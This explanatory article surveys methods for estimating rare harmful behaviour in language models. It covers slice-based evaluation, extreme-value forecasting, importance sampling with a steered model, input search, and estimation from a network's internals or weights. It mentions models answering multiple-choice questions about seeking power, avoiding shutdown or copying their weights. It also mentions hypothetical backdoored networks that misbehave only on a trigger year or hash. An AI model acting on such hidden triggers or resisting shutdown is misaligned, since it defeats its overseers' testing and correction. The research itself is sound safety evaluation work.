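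The fault was much more visible to users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

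Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further faults from spring 2026. One deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions a user had left idle for more than an hour. A benchmark that runs without a break would never create such a session. Another came from an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so Anthropic released it. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and it withdrew the instruction four days after release. A 3% drop isn't especially hard to measure, but the original tests didn't include the affected tasks.

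### Reporting by item and by slice

Most of these difficulties disappear once testers know which slice to examine. If the model always warns people about the town, one question about it is enough. If it warns them one time in ten, testers need 29 questions about the town to have a 95% chance of seeing the warning at least once, whereas they would need about 3 million random user queries for the same chance.

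Testers who suspect only that the model treats some towns oddly could ask one question about each of 50,000 towns on a list. If the list includes this town, they are certain to ask about it, and they need only a sixth as many queries as the 300,000 random ones. One strange answer in 50,000 would still barely change the average, so the testers would have to look at individual answers, for example by searching them for warnings.

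Each slice needs enough items to give a precise estimate. With 38 subtle fractures, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 5 points. A slice needs 1,600 items to reduce the standard error to 1 point at 80% accuracy. Splitting an existing benchmark into many small slices therefore produces noisy results, and developers may have to collect new items for the slices that matter most.

Checking many slices also produces false alarms, as with the 50 ImageNet classes that would seem to change by chance. Hua and colleagues found that 17.8% of the changes they tested in overall bias scores were individually significant, but only 11.4% remained so after they corrected for the number of tests. A developer can also retest a suspicious slice with new items before acting on the result.

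Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should state the margin in advance, test both models on the same items against that margin, and report churn as well as the change in accuracy. They should also state how many items the claim requires and publish the result for each item. Item results are particularly useful for rare behaviours because other people can group the items in ways the developer did not consider.

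After a failure, developers can add a test for that fault. OpenAI said it would include sycophancy in its checks before release, and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. One of the faults in Anthropic's 2025 case occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. Such tests are sensitive and need few resources, but developers can write them only after they think of the fault or someone reports it.

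A slice that nobody has named is much harder to find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find one. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, which works only for those they think of. Experts can also read through the model's mistakes for patterns, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. Or a program can group similar cases by the model's internal signals and flag groups with many errors. This last method found the right division on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a group with few errors but only 17% in a group with many. On X-rays of limbs, it largely failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

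Recent work on medical images describes the same obstacles. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records needed to define the relevant groups are often incomplete or missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a further problem with automatic grouping. Training tends to make a network ignore differences irrelevant to its task, such as how a machine acquired an image. If such a difference causes errors, the affected images may not be close together in the network's internal signals, so the program will not group them. All these methods also start from cases in the test set, so they can't find faults on kinds of input that the set lacks.

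## Estimating the chance of behaviour that testing has not shown

Because a language model gives every possible response some probability, testers can calculate or estimate the chance of a bad answer without seeing one. Some methods use these probabilities to forecast behaviour over far more queries than anyone can test. Others use the network's internal signals, or its weights alone.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

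Jones and colleagues first calculate how likely each query in a modest test set is to elicit the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact response, this takes a single run of the model per query, because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They then estimate how much the highest of these probabilities would rise in a larger set, since much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour.

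The estimate relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and apply it to a score based on the elicitation probability $p$:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p) .$$

The score rises with $p$, from −2.22 at 0.01% to 0.37 at 50%. Under the Gumbel assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, when $\psi$ is high. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and converting it back gives the probability:

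$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} , \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}} .$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, but two points are enough for a small example. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line through these points has $a=-8.0$ and $b=-22.4$.

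| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

If the same line described all queries, sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have less than a 1% chance of showing the behaviour. A million queries would produce about eight bad answers.

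The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If the worst test query had an elicitation probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### Forecast errors on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad output. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

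The table shows the typical factor by which forecasts from 1,000 queries were wrong, calculated from the average errors the paper reports.

| Quantity forecast | Line fitted to the highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 22 | 210 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 19 | 330 |

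An error of a factor of 20 is large, but the forecasts can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of all its forecasts of that quantity, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model seem safer than it is.

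These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when it would exceed 50%. But the experiment required at least a million sampled answers for each substance.

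The team also tested behaviour that users had not tried to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer, such as to act as a health assistant) and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

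### Queries missing from the sample

The forecast depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones. They did in these experiments, because the team randomly divided queries that one model had written from one set of instructions. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test how well the forecasts hold up under such changes. They also forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

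Even a sample from the right distribution can miss an important group of queries. The obscure town comes up in one user query in 100,000, so a test of 1,000 queries would probably miss it. Suppose the model always warns people about this town and has only a small chance of giving such a warning about any other place. If the other places produced the scores in the example, the fitted line would put the highest elicitation probability in 100,000 queries at 2.1%, when the true value is close to 100%. The line would also imply that a query with a 90% chance of producing the warning occurs only once in about $3\times10^{17}$ queries.

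Testers can't detect this error from the calculation. The ten highest scores in a sample can lie perfectly on a line even if a separate cluster of queries outside the sample would score much higher. Extreme value theory describes sufficiently large samples, and a good fit alone doesn't establish that a sample is large enough.

The method works much better for behaviour that is rare on every query than for behaviour confined to a few queries. If every query has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, testers can measure that chance with a handful of queries, provided they can calculate the probability directly. Over 100,000 such queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. The method can forecast behaviour confined to a few queries only when elicitation probabilities rise gradually towards those queries, so that the highest scores in the sample belong to the same tail of the distribution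 as theirs.

### Measuring the risk of one query

Testers must measure elicitation probabilities before using them, which requires a lot of computation when a bad answer can take many forms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why a few samples aren't enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five models without using tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

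Their cheaper method is importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. To make this unsafe model, they add a fixed list of numbers to the original model's internal signals, which pushes it towards harmful answers. If $p(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the unsafe one, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

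$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i) .$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe model one time in five. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model, so testers count it as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. If testers sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

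In practice the weights vary, and a few answers with very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues keep the unsafe model close to the original. They can blend the two models' predictions, or use the unsafe model only for the first few tokens and the original for the rest of the answer. They choose the best settings by running a search on a tenth of the queries.

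The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also did as well as or better than plain sampling at estimating the chance of invented facts and of excessive agreement with the user, on 20 leading questions for each.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 answers from the original model and left out queries for which none of these was harmful. A query with a true risk of one in 10,000 would have no harmful answers in such a sample about 37% of the time. They report an estimated risk of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one query, which is too small to check by plain sampling. If the unsafe model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too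 low.

The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and they point out that such judges make mistakes. They tested the method on single questions, with models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* describes another way to use a model that fails more often. The method interpolates between that model and the original, measures the failure rate on mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolates to the original. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture moves toward the original, so if failures drop from 10% to 1% in one step, the line predicts 0.1% after the next equal step. The authors warn that this relationship is empirical and may not hold in other settings. Importance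 sampling doesn't rely on this assumption, but it requires calculating how likely each answer was under both models.

### Small changes in wording

Both methods measure behaviour that is rare on the queries testers choose, but neither can find a query they leave out, and a slight difference in wording can change the risk. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated risk of less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. This is the most extreme of 25 versions, but it shows that a low risk on one query is weak evidence about a reworded one.

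They then used the estimates to forecast the risk of unseen queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries has a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a higher risk is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

If 99.9% of queries have a risk of at most 50%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries has a risk above 50%. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as a test set to forecast the risk of the other 70%. The forecasts closely matched the results at different values of $\tau$.

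This test is easier than it sounds because the two sets contain different wordings of almost entirely the same requests. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request end up in the larger set is about one in 7,500, so the expected number of completely new requests among the 309 is only 0.04. The larger set is also only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but a test of new requests would have to keep every paraphrase of some requests out of the test set.

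### Searching for bad inputs

Testers can also search for queries that produce a bad answer. A typical search program changes a prompt repeatedly, keeping changes that make the bad answer more likely. This can uncover behaviour that random sampling would almost never reach. But Jones and colleagues note that a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss other cases because it tries the wrong kinds of input or stops improving before it reaches the worst input.

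Suppose a search finds a string of 20 meaningless tokens that makes a model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ such strings, so ordinary users would practically never type this one by accident. It still matters if an attacker can run the same search, or if someone publishes the string. Its importance therefore depends on who uses the model, which the search doesn't measure.

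The obscure town shows the opposite problem, because someone searching for dangerous chemistry would have no reason to ask about it. Even a search for unusual travel warnings could fail if only that town's name triggers the behaviour, since trying other names would give no hint of which name to try next.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example where search must fail. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input matches a particular 256-bit value. Nobody can practically work backwards from a cryptographic hash to an input that produces it, so no search will find a matching input. But someone who recognised the hash calculation in the network could still estimate that a random input matches with a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

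Search works best for behaviour that only a few inputs trigger. It can also find queries whose elicitation probability is low but higher than that of most queries, if the program scores the probability of the target answer instead of one sampled response. In either case, search finds examples but does not measure how often they would occur. Wu and Hilton estimate that frequency with importance sampling over inputs. They search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, then weight each one by how likely it was in the original distribution. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

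Forecasts can also help testers decide how to search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a model that writes many test queries using little compute for each and one that writes fewer but better queries using more compute for each. The choices based on forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the choices based on forecasts were right 79% of the time.

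### Estimating from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic action without finding any input that causes it. This would involve identifying conditions inside the network that would lead to the action and estimating how likely they are to occur together. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

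The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. If one cause activates all 20 features, the true probability is one in 100. To be useful, the method has to detect such connections even when they hardly ever appear in ordinary data.

One version follows the distribution of signals through the network. It starts with a description of the inputs, such as the average of each input number and how pairs of them vary together, and calculates an approximate description of the signals after each layer. It uses the description at the output to estimate the probability of the catastrophic action.

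The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network produced each signal. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but a method that treats them as unrelated coin flips would estimate a 50% chance of a match. The center concludes that a better method would have to analyse all the layers together.

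Accurately estimating such probabilities for every possible network is also believed to be computationally infeasible. The center hopes for estimates good enough to detect a system that deliberately behaves badly. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers may never produce a convincing input from 2032, but the network must contain some way of recognising that year.

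### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested the approach on language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on inputs from eight precisely defined distributions. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each distribution.

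Because the model always output its top prediction, each input produced the token either every time or never. The experiment therefore tests behaviour confined to a few inputs, not behaviour with a small chance of appearing on every input.

For each input, the method based on internals takes the signals just before the model's output and splits them into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. Importance sampling performed best, followed by this method and then plain sampling.

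Parulekar and Liu (2026) later reported, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's comparison had hidden this failure because they first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. That adjustment would be impossible for a real risk, whose probability is unknown. Without it, the method that recombined internal signals was the strongest of the earlier methods, although it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

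Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal signals, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and replaces the rest with slightly changed copies of those it kept. It repeats this until enough of the signals produce the token. If it keeps a tenth of the population at each of eight stages, for example, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

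The new method was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

The staged method still relies on samples. It fits a simple distribution to the signals from ordinary inputs and assumes that the same distribution describes the signals from rare inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in the tails of this distribution. This method could therefore also miss a separate cluster of inputs if its signals were unlike any in the sample.

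### Calculating probabilities from the weights

More recent work at the Alignment Research Center avoids running inputs through the network. In 2025, the center refocused its research on the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling (Eric, 2025, *ARC progress update*). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer. The networks had random weights and had not been trained.

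Their method tracks the average of each signal, how signals vary together, and further quantities called cumulants that describe departures from a bell curve. It calculates how each layer changes these quantities, through to the output. For networks of fixed depth and sufficient width $n$, they prove that the method can reach a small enough target error in about $1/n$ of the time sampling takes. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

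The advantage was even greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as running $N$ samples. If $N$ is one million, that would be a probability of one in 100 million.

These results don't yet apply to trained language models. In a random network, the distribution of the signals stays close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. Training can make particular complicated relationships between signals important, and the method can't identify which ones to track. The center suggests updating a list of them after each training step, but it has not shown that this works. The method also becomes less efficient as networks get deeper. A public contest in 2026, the ARC White-Box Estimation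 Challenge, has drawn work on this problem, including the AI-assisted entry *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026).

If the approach worked for trained models, developers could use the estimates during training as well as testing. An estimate calculated from the weights could account for a rare but very severe event even if ordinary training never sampled it. In a first demonstration, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used such estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but the method did no better than ordinary training.

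In principle, estimation from the weights could handle behaviour that occurs on only a few inputs. It could also handle behaviour that is rare on every query, if the calculation included the random choice of tokens. But it needs an exact description of the inputs, which is available for board games or simulations but not for what people ask a chatbot. For the obscure town, testers would not need an example of a query about it, but they would still need a distribution that gives such queries some probability and a definition of bad behaviour that includes the warning.
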